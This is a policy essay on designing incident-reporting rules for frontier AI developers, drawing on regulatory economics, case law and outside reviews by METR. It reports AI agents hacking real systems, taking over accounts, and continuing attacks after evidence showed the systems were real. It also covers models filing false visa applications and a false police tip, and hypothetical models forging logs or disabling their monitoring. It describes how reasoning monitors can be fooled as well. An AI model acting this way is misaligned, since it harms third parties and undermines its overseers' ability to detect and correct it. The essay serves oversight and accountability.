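Redaction matters most when it keeps information from the regulator as well as the public. NHTSA can read the crash narratives that Tesla withholds from the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, in the lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, the state knows little more than the public does.

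A firm can also supply a large number but few details, as Amazon did. According to the California complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The number is still the most revealing figure from the affair, and it came from an investigation rather than from the standing duty to report.

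OpenAI disputes that it has been evasive. In a statement to CNBC that Smalley quotes, the company pointed to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned and its notices to affected organisations. It said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Other labs probably do have the problem, but that is no reason for OpenAI to withhold details of its own incidents.

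Legal challenges are slower and more expensive, but the regulator at least knows which information the firm is withholding. They succeed when a firm can attack the law itself. X did that in California and never had to file the disputed reports, whereas in Australia it eventually paid slightly more than the sum it had first refused to pay.

A firm can gain more by shaping a rule before it passes than from any of these responses, because it can't break a duty that never became law. Besides narrowing the trigger, the changes to California's SB 53 raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers. Lobbying is legal, and some of the industry's objections to the bill were reasonable.

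### Which gaps were deliberate

Cruise is the clearest case of deliberate omission, since it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors admitted concealing a deadly defect for almost two years, and GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to leaving out safety data. These admissions establish that the companies failed to disclose what they had to, but not who made that decision or why.

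Tesla's redactions and X's refusals of researchers' requests were also deliberate, but the companies made them openly and gave reasons. Because regulators knew about these decisions, they could test the reasons, as the European Commission did with X's.

Fiat Chrysler's coding faults, the blank dates in Honda's files and Roche's unassessed reports all look accidental. But a firm can choose to leave an accidental fault uncorrected. Honda's software caused some of its omissions, and people who had reason to know about them did not correct them for years.

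The evidence is not enough to establish why Tesla reported crashes months late, why one maker of glucose monitors sent all its late reports in the month of a recall, or why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the EU. In each case the answer depends on which employees knew what, and when, which internal messages often record but incident reports seldom do.

### When reporting pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, explain that people who have caused harm may report it because they would rather accept a smaller but certain penalty than risk a larger one if the authorities find out. A well-designed penalty discount also benefits the regulator, which no longer has to investigate those who confess.

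The same reasoning applies to an incident report. Let R be what a report costs the firm, including lawyers, repairs and lost sales. If the firm hides the incident, the regulator finds out with probability p, and the firm then pays a fine F as well as R. The expected cost of hiding is therefore p × (F + R), and reporting is cheaper when:

R < p × (F + R), or equivalently F > R × (1 − p) / p

Suppose R is $20 million. If the chance p that the regulator finds out about an incident is 20%, the fine must exceed $80 million for reporting to cost the firm less than staying silent. If p is 80%, a fine just over $5 million is enough. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured R or p for an AI developer, but they show how much a regulator gains from being able to discover incidents by itself.

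California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too low in both examples. With R at $20 million, the chance of discovery would have to exceed about 95% to make reporting worthwhile. If that chance is 20%, reporting is worthwhile only when it costs the firm less than $250,000. A developer would therefore have a financial reason to report routine incidents but not embarrassing ones. The EU's maximum is much higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of €900 million, so with R at €20 million, a 3% chance of discovery would be enough if the company expected the Commission to impose the full amount.

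A crude guess at p for OpenAI is about 4%. Outsiders revealed at least three of its incidents (Hugging Face, RubyGems and the German website), and the guess assumes that these are among the 80 losses of control the company reportedly acknowledged. At that rate, hiding a $20 million incident would make financial sense unless the fine exceeded about $500 million. The guess is probably too low for serious incidents, because victims notice them more readily and many of the 80 may have been trivial. It may be too high for incidents in which a model deceives its developer without touching anyone else's systems.

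An inspection also raises p only to the extent that it detects hidden incidents. If a regulator inspects half of all developers and its inspectors spot 40% of the hidden incidents at those developers, p is 0.2. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to allow for such errors, and find that self-reporting becomes more valuable to the regulator as its examinations become less accurate.

Kaplow and Shavell also work out how large the discount for reporting should be. In the first example above, a firm caught hiding an incident pays $100 million in total, so one that reports should pay no more than $20 million, an 80% discount. With an 80% chance of discovery, the discount only needs to be 20%. So a developer that discloses an incident nobody else could have found needs much more leniency than one that reports an incident after its victim has. They thought real discounts were often too small.

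### What the model leaves out

The formula applies to a firm that already knows about the incident, but a firm can also choose not to look. Suppose a law fines only those who knew of an incident and hid it. With R at $20 million and a 20% chance of discovery, a firm that never looks faces an expected cost of $4 million. If it looks, finds the incident and reports it, it pays $20 million plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine for concealment makes no difference, because a firm that never looks has concealed nothing. It does run the risk that an undetected problem could become much more expensive.

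This problem arose in American environmental law decades ago. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes how firms that audited themselves faced significant fines for violations that regulators might never have detected. Several states responded by keeping such audits out of court, and others proposed immunity for firms that reported and corrected what they found. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy offering incentives to firms that discover, disclose and correct violations.

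Firms also stay silent when they honestly don't know whether a rule applies to them. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A bigger fine can't make such a firm report, although it might lead the firm to check. When the definition is unclear, as with "materially increased catastrophic risk", a bigger fine may instead lead cautious developers to report everything, while bolder ones still rely on their lawyers' reading of it.

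Damage to a firm's reputation can make concealment much more expensive than the formula suggests. If a firm would lose $20 million in business after a prompt report but $100 million after an exposed cover-up, a 20% chance of discovery makes the expected cost of hiding equal to the cost of reporting, even with no fine. Cruise, for example, lost its permits partly because regulators no longer trusted it.

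Reputation can also give a lab reason to withhold a warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a lab that warns others about a dangerous capability also reveals how far its research has got, and a competitor may respond by investing sooner. The most advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often in the model. Paying labs to report produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to spur a rival. Adding a confidential channel alongside the public one can greatly reduce that effect. The paper has no data on actual labs, and its model concerns warnings about capabilities. A competitor might learn less from a report that an AI model forged its log.

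The formula also treats the firm as one person, but the employee who finds an incident may gain nothing from reporting it and risk annoying the boss. Personal liability changes the employee's incentives. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a threat of prison strengthens the incentive to report and costs society nothing if everyone reports, since nobody then goes to prison. In practice, people who fear personal liability may write less down, much as General Motors told staff to avoid the word "defect".

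Florida has already sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that they hid serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings. The case concerns harm to users rather than incident reports, but executives at other developers will presumably take note.

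Finally, a firm deals with the same regulator repeatedly. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators treated voluntary reports of violations as a sign that a company was policing itself well, and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere. Fewer inspections later can therefore offset some of the harm a firm suffers by reporting. AI developers have had less reason to expect this. Anthropic disclosed its false visa applications and police tip on 9 October, and within three weeks the FTC had demanded documents and testimony from its executives. The FTC's investigation had begun earlier, so the disclosure may not have caused the demands, but other developers could easily conclude that it did.

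### Whether inspections, fines and leniency raise reporting

How firms respond is hard to test outside a laboratory. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) point out that field studies lack reliable information on what individual firms report, and that nobody knows whether uninspected firms are complying. The best evidence comes from industries where firms must report on a fixed schedule, because a missing report is easy to notice.

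Quebec required its 59 pulp and paper mills to report their water pollution every month, but only 46 did so regularly between 1985 and 1990. Over those six years the province carried out 54 inspections to sample the mills' waste water, fewer than one per mill. Laplante and Rilstone (1996), in *Environmental Inspections and Emissions of the Pulp and Paper Industry in Quebec*, found that inspections led mills to report more often, and that both inspections and the threat of inspection reduced the pollution mills reported. Their analysis accounted for officials not choosing mills at random and for possible differences between mills that reported and those that did not.

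Lower figures could mean cleaner water or less honest reports. To check, Laplante and Rilstone compared the pollution that mills measured in front of an inspector with what the same mills reported for that month, and found no systematic falsification. They describe this as a very simple test, but more than a third of the monthly figures from the regular reporters exceeded the legal limit, so these mills were willing to report their own violations. Lying would also have been riskier because fraud was a serious crime and unionised workers were likely to tell the regulator about wrongdoing.

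An earlier American study by Wesley Magat and Kip Viscusi, which Laplante and Rilstone set out to extend, had similar results. Each inspection reduced paper mills' reported organic pollution by about 20%, and mills reported more often afterwards. But only 77 of the 194 sources in the federal database had submitted reports, so the study provides little evidence about the rest. Inspectors in neither study could check earlier reports, because the waste water was gone. If an AI developer keeps its logs, an inspector could look back years later at what it failed to report.

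In a laboratory, researchers can see every accident. In *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, Friesen and Gangadharan (2012) had 115 people, mostly students, play firms whose production could cause accidents. Over 30 rounds, the players chose how much to spend on prevention and faced random inspections. In the last 20 rounds, 59 players could choose whether to report their accidents, while the other 56 had to state after each round whether they had had one. Both groups faced the same fines, which the researchers set so that hiding an accident paid better on average than reporting it.

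The players who had to make a statement reported 20% of their accidents, compared with 10% for those who could choose whether to report. In theory there should have been no difference, but some people who were willing to stay silent apparently disliked lying outright. About half of all players never reported an accident, and only 4% always did. Companies may behave differently from students who earned about A$43 a session. Still, the result counts against NHTSA's decision in 2025 to stop requiring monthly confirmations from companies that had no crashes to report, because a company can now hide a crash without signing a false statement.

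There is less evidence on fines. American companies have been more likely to disclose environmental violations after a recent inspection or prosecution, as the model predicts, since both make discovery seem more likely. Fining one plant also appears to deter others by showing that the regulator is serious, but that finding is about pollution rather than honest reporting. None of this research isolates the effect of a larger fine on reporting when the chance of discovery stays the same.

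Leniency has had mixed results. Toffel and Short found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, though some may have been planning to improve anyway. The EPA's incentives seem to have attracted mainly disclosures of minor violations. Firms did not use the policy to report significant ones, apparently because the terms were a bad deal for them.

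## Designs that could yield reliable data from frontier developers

The expert report behind California's law recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers, who know most about their own risks and safeguards, would explain them, and outsiders would check the explanations. Bommasani and colleagues saw whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public information as the main ways to improve transparency. They also thought existing regulators could deal with some of the harms that incident reports revealed, without new powers over AI.

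SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is more hopeful. It calls the law a critical first step, but says California still has to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort the reports it receives. Ziosi and colleagues expect these early choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The vehicle cases support this expectation, since carmakers still report in much the same categories as they did in 2003.

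### What should trigger a report

Actual harm is the easiest reporting trigger to apply. Two honest companies will usually agree on whether someone died, and a small office can read every report. But officials tend to hear about deaths and wrecked infrastructure anyway, and Arnold and Llerena argue that a law limited to such events gives the government little new information.

A legislature could instead list events that developers must report even if no one is hurt, such as the theft of a model's weights, a model's unauthorised access to somebody else's system, or a model disabling or falsifying its monitoring. An engineer can recognise these events without predicting whether they will lead to a catastrophe. An exception for harmless mistakes by staff would address the trade groups' main objection.

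The list must also include only events a person has confirmed, because automated alerts are far too numerous. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of hacking, its first scan flagged 9.2 million. A closer scan of those found only the four serious incidents the company already knew about.

A fixed list of reportable incidents goes out of date and would probably omit unforeseen ones, such as a model sending the police a false murder tip. Arnold and Llerena would therefore require reports of events likely to change what the government or the public believes about risk. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, showed advanced ability in a field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. They would also require reports of model theft and loss of control, whether or not they meet this test.

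Under this trigger, a developer has to guess what would surprise a regulator, and the developer with the most incidents may be the least surprised by a new one. Arnold and Llerena would address this by letting an agency refine the trigger by regulation, adding new kinds of event and dropping those that have become well understood. They would also use a broad trigger for brief reports and a narrower one for disclosures that take more work. Developers could reasonably fear that an agency would keep adding kinds of event. The legislature could limit this by making each addition lapse after, say, two years unless the agency justified it again.

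The idea of reporting information about risk as well as harm predates all of these laws. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers share safety-critical information with government, other companies and civil society. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

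Incidents too small to report individually need different treatment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites a comparison of the Californian and EU rules which found that neither adds up such incidents when they are related. If a model tries a forbidden password in 40 sessions and fails each time, each session looks trivial, but together they show a pattern. A developer could report these near misses quarterly, with a count for each type and a full description of one typical case. The description matters because NHTSA found counts alone to be among the least useful data it received.

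The reporting trigger should apply from a model's first test and to everyone involved in it. Anthropic's July incidents happened in evaluations it ran with an outside company, Irregular, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in ten of its own test runs. A rule could require testing companies to report such events to the developer within a few days, as American drug distributors must do with side effects.

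### When a report is due

A short first notice followed by a full report suits an incident that is still unfolding, and the EU's code of practice already stages reports this way. If a long report would interfere with containing the incident, Arnold and Llerena would require only a simple notice at first, with the remaining details due after the incident is over or when officials ask for them.

Anthropic's experience shows why an early account should be short. On 30 July it said its three incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that the models had been too ready to believe this, despite considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. Its researchers reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the middle of the attack, with clearer evidence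 that the surroundings were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly, and should not have based such strong claims on the model's own statements.

By then the first explanation had reached legislators. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

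The mistake was about why the models acted as they did, which nobody needed to know in the first week. Opponents of short deadlines could cite it as proof that haste produces mistakes, but a first notice could ask only for the dates, the systems involved and whether the incident was over, and leave causes to the full report.

It is harder to decide when the reporting period should start. Starting it at confirmation gives the regulator fewer false alarms but lets the developer delay its own deadline by investigating slowly. Starting it at the first automated alert would set millions of periods running at once. New York's "reasonable belief" standard is a sensible compromise, and a backstop would strengthen it. For example, a notice could be due 14 days after an employee first looks into a suspicious event, even if the inquiry is still open. In the invented case of the forged log, the notice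 would be due on day 15, however long the lawyers took. If the suspicion turned out to be wrong, the developer could withdraw the notice in a sentence.

No starting point helps if nobody looks. Anthropic found its fourth incident, which dated from January, in August.

### Monitoring, logs and signatures

Anthropic found its incidents because of outside organizations rather than through routine monitoring. It began searching because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set in which the model could also reach the internet. Staff noticed the omission while gathering files for METR, the non-profit Anthropic had asked to investigate, and the fourth incident was in that set.

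A legal duty to monitor would make such searches routine, but a developer could meet it with a poor monitor, and even a careful developer's monitor can fail in unexpected ways. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three July incidents. One type, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Developers could run such tests every year on past incidents, including other companies', and report the share that their monitors caught. This would give regulators some evidence of the share of events that a firm detects, which they cannot get from the number of reports.

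If developers keep raw logs, they can later correct a monitor's failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the setting turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the recording of flagged ones on the platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. A rule requiring developers to keep only their alerts would have preserved nothing, because anyone looking for the dangerous requests afterwards would have had to search the raw transcripts.

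Sidhu and colleagues propose keeping records of what an agent did and any changes in its permissions, along with the company's decisions about safeguards and who approved them. Records of those decisions help an investigator establish what the company knew, which the outside report on OpenAI's breach did not do. Privacy is the main difficulty, because logs of public use contain people's conversations, and removing names does not always hide who they are. Logs of internal tests seldom raise that problem, so a law could start with those and require developers to keep them for several years. If developers had to keep logs for only six months, the logs of the January incident could have been deleted before anyone found it.

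A named company officer could sign a statement every quarter, even when there was nothing to report. In the laboratory experiment where players had accidents, those who had to make a statement reported twice as many accidents as those who could stay silent. However, an officer who fears prosecution might avoid learning about incidents or tell colleagues to write less down. The statement could therefore list the systems the company monitored, those it did not, and what it found. The officer would be liable only for knowingly false statements.

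Inspectors could then compare the statement with a random sample of logs, as the inspectors of Roche compared the company's files with its procedures. Developers have good reason to worry about copies of their logs leaving the premises, so inspectors could read the logs there.

### What METR learned from withheld material

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can gain from a company's private files. The reviews cover risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Incident reports present a similar difficulty, because in both cases a company describes its own safety and holds most of the evidence.

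Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used the internal version of the August report. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

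The withheld examples did not change the verdict, but they weakened one of the reasons for it. This matters because safety will depend more on the safeguards as models become more capable.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) produced a similar result on another subject, the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report described a significant speed-up of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two, and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic also thought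 the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but it hid how close to two that estimate was.

Outside reviewers with access to non-public material can dispute a developer's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) used such material to review Anthropic's February report, in which the company called the risk from automated research very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

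The public could check little of the November work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose such redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Regulators could require the same disclosures in any public version of an incident report. Readers would at least know when something important was missing, which they cannot tell from Tesla's blacked-out narratives.

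Developers have kept different kinds of control over these investigations:

| Outside review | What the reviewers could examine | What the developer controlled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face breach | The agents' actions over 18 days | The period and several excluded subjects |
| Anthropic's risk report, October | The internal version of the report | A right to veto or redact the review, which it did not use |
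| Anthropic's research speed, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redaction of non-public information |
| Anthropic's four hacking incidents | Transcripts from beyond the incidents, and staff who may share confidential information | Any extension past eight weeks needs its agreement |

Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators like these, who would also report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

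SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors because Anthropic can end METR's access when it likes, while a bank cannot send its supervisors away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of them. These are good objections to relying on a voluntary arrangement, but METR's criticisms suggest that embedded reviewers still learn a good deal. A law could answer most of the objections by giving reviewers a right of access, letting the regulator choose them and set their questions, and paying them from a levy on developers.

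### Staff, victims and cloud providers

Employees can reveal an incident that their company has decided not to report, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers inside AI developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Tips can strengthen information orders, which are weakest when a regulator does not know what to ask for. A tip can be useful even if the employee has a grudge or saw only part of the event, because the regulator only needs to learn from it which records to request.

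Victims have no reason to protect the developer, but they often don't know that anything has happened. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but Axios reported that Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July disclosure and neither had noticed anything.

Cloud providers sometimes hold the missing evidence. OpenAI's continuing review of the Hugging Face breach found that its agents had taken over accounts on four public services, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data. One account reportedly belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, which said its own platform remained secure. That may well be true, but the case shows how two companies can each leave an incident to the other, since a provider may regard a stolen password as its customer's problem.

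A rule could require providers to tell both the customer and the regulator when they find signs that an AI agent has taken over an account. Customers would rightly object to providers searching their files for such signs, but login and traffic records would often be enough. Some of the largest providers also build their own models or invest in developers, so a regulator should not rely on providers alone.

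### Estimating how many incidents are missing

A regulator with two separate lists of incidents can use their overlap to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in a year. Victims, whistleblowers, researchers and cloud providers report 30, and 12 incidents appear on both lists. The developer therefore reported 12 of the 30 incidents that outsiders found, or 40%. If it reported 40% of all incidents, the total is 40 divided by 0.4, which is the same as:

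estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither. The estimate is rough because the lists share few incidents. Any total from about 70 to 170 would be reasonably consistent with the same figures.

The calculation works only if the two lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. AI incidents will seldom meet that condition. Suppose there were 200 incidents, of which 50 involved a model reaching somebody else's system and 150 stayed inside the developer's own systems. Outsiders find 30 of the 50 and none of the 150. The developer reports 20 of the 50, or 40%, and 20 of the 150. About 12 incidents will then appear on both lists, which is 40% of the 30 that outsiders found. The regulator has the same numbers as before, so it again estimates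 100 incidents, half the true total.

The method still works if the regulator counts only incidents that reached outside systems. The estimate is then 20 × 30 / 12, or 50, which is correct. The regulator can therefore use it to assess how honestly and thoroughly a developer reports incidents that outsiders have some chance of seeing, but not those that no outsider could have seen, such as a forged log.

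Incidents on one list can also prompt additions to the other. If the developer reads about the 18 incidents it left out and then reports them, its list grows to 58 and the overlap to 30. The estimate becomes 58 × 30 / 30, or 58, so the developer appears to have reported everything. To avoid this, the regulator should count only reports that the developer filed before the outside source came forward. The lists still would not be fully independent, because one company's disclosure can prompt a search at another, as OpenAI's did at Anthropic.

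Dependence can also push the estimate up. Suppose the victims of eight shared incidents don't report them because they know the developer already has. The outside list falls to 22 and the overlap to four, so the estimate rises to 220 although nothing else has changed.

The regulator also has to recognise when two reports describe the same event, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Anthropic, for example, counted seven test runs as four hacking incidents because four of the runs attacked the same target. A victim might count those four runs as four separate incidents.

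News reports make a poor second list. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared media accounts of self-driving car incidents with the crash reports that companies must file in California. The media database held only 75 incidents over more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days, and models built on it could not establish the level of risk. Developers should also report how many test runs they did and how long their agents worked, because incident counts cannot show risk without a measure of use. The equivalent measure for cars is mileage, which NHTSA declined to collect.

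A random sample of the developer's logs is a better second list because the inspector chooses it without regard to what the developer reported. It also covers incidents that stayed inside the company. The inspector would still need different search tools from the developer's to avoid missing the same events.

### Penalties and protection for those who report

American aviation separates the people who collect safety reports from those who punish. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration and has no power to penalise anyone. Its analysts remove names before sharing what they learn.

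A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or a licence suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must be the pilot's first on record in five years. These conditions address the common objection that immunity protects the reckless. The ten-day deadline also gives pilots a reason to report before they know whether the regulator has noticed.

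A confidential reporting scheme like the one for pilots could take reports from AI engineers and testers and share the lessons without naming them. Protecting their identities would be harder than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train frontier models. Other developers might guess where a report about an unusual attack had come from. Pilots also have a licence to protect and their own lives at stake, whereas an engineer may gain little from reporting. The law would have to bar employers from trying to identify or punish people who report, and some engineers would still not take the risk.

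Aviation's confidential reports are voluntary, so nobody can use them to work out how common a problem is. They supplement compulsory reports of accidents and serious incidents, and AI would also need both kinds.

India's 2025 guidelines apply a similar principle to organisations, which can report incidents without threat of penalty. This removes an important reason for companies not to report, but it gives them little incentive to do so, and guidelines cannot compel them. Weak legal force is common among the jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, where only 22% of the provisions are in binding law.

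A sensible compromise, in line with the self-reporting model, is to protect developers that report incidents promptly and heavily penalize those that don't. A prosecutor could not use the report itself as evidence against the developer, but could still bring a case based on logs, witnesses or a victim's account. The protection would not cover deliberate harm or a misleading report. The penalty for hiding an incident would have to be far higher than California's $1 million. Developers that fail to monitor their models should also be penalized, because otherwise their safest option would be to avoid looking for incidents.

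A careless developer would still be liable for the damage. Victims might object that the design is too lenient, but under the present rules they might never learn who had attacked them.

### Confidentiality, cost and overlapping duties

A regulator could publish much of an incident report without helping attackers or competitors. Within a few weeks, it could release the developer's name, the type of event, and the dates of the incident and the report. Outsiders who discovered an incident could then check whether the developer had reported it. Developers are right that full reports would help attackers and competitors. A report on a stolen password, for example, might reveal how a company protects its weights. The regulator could therefore hold back the technical account until the developer had fixed the weakness.

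Officials should share some information faster. Arnold and Llerena point out that a software flaw exploited by one company's agents may exist at many other companies, so officials need the power to warn them. They also want states to share assessments of unreleased models with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act already allows confidential exchanges with countries outside the EU. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, but a report may be of no use if only a small state office sees it.

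The staff time needed for inspections is easier to estimate now that METR has carried out an assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. A regulator doing this twice a year at six developers would need about seven full-time staff. Their salaries would be affordable and small compared with the cost of training a model. But this estimate covers only one question about each company and excludes the developer's own time.

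Finding the staff may be harder than paying them. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives incident reports. These moves show how few people do this kind of work, and how often a regulator will have to hire from the companies it oversees or lose staff to them. They are not evidence of bias, because they came after the work on the report was finished.

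Overlapping reporting duties waste some of that effort. A breach that affected both Europe and the United States could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, each with its own deadline and form. A shared form with a common set of questions and a few extra ones for each authority would solve most of this. Bommasani and colleagues similarly encourage states to work towards harmonised rules.

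A single federal law would be simpler still, but it might replace stronger rules with weaker ones. Mowshowitz raises this objection to Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in 2026 and would have overridden significant parts of state law. A federal law that copied SB 53 would have the gap ARI identified, and states could no longer fill it.

### Three workable combinations

**Listed events, logs and audits.** A state could amend its law to cover listed events even if they caused no harm, require a first notice within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one had occurred, and make developers keep test logs and sign a quarterly statement. Illinois-style auditors would search a random sample of the logs to answer questions set by the state. Under this design, the developer would have to report the forged log by about day 18, and an auditor might find it if the developer did not. The design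 would miss new kinds of event until someone updated the list, and any event that neither the company's monitors nor the auditor's tools recognised.

**Resident inspectors.** A national regulator, or the EU, could place staff inside the few largest developers, with a legal right to read logs and internal messages and to speak to anyone. Inspectors might hear about the forged log on day 1, when the engineer noticed it, without anyone first having to decide whether it met the definition of a reportable incident. This is the strongest design for internal deployment, but it would miss incidents at smaller developers and at the thousands of companies that build products on a model. Inspectors who spent years in the same offices might come to share the developer's view of what is normal, so the regulator would need to rotate them.

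**Confidential reports and information orders.** A government could set up a protected channel through which staff, victims and cloud providers report incidents to a body that cannot impose penalties. A separate regulator could order a developer to hand over its records after a serious incident. This is the cheapest of the three designs, and it would suit countries that host no frontier developer and cannot easily inspect one. Officials would learn of the forged log only if an engineer chose to report it, and they could not produce a reliable count of incidents. But a government could start this design sooner than the other two, and the first year's reports would help legislators decide which events belong on a compulsory reporting list.
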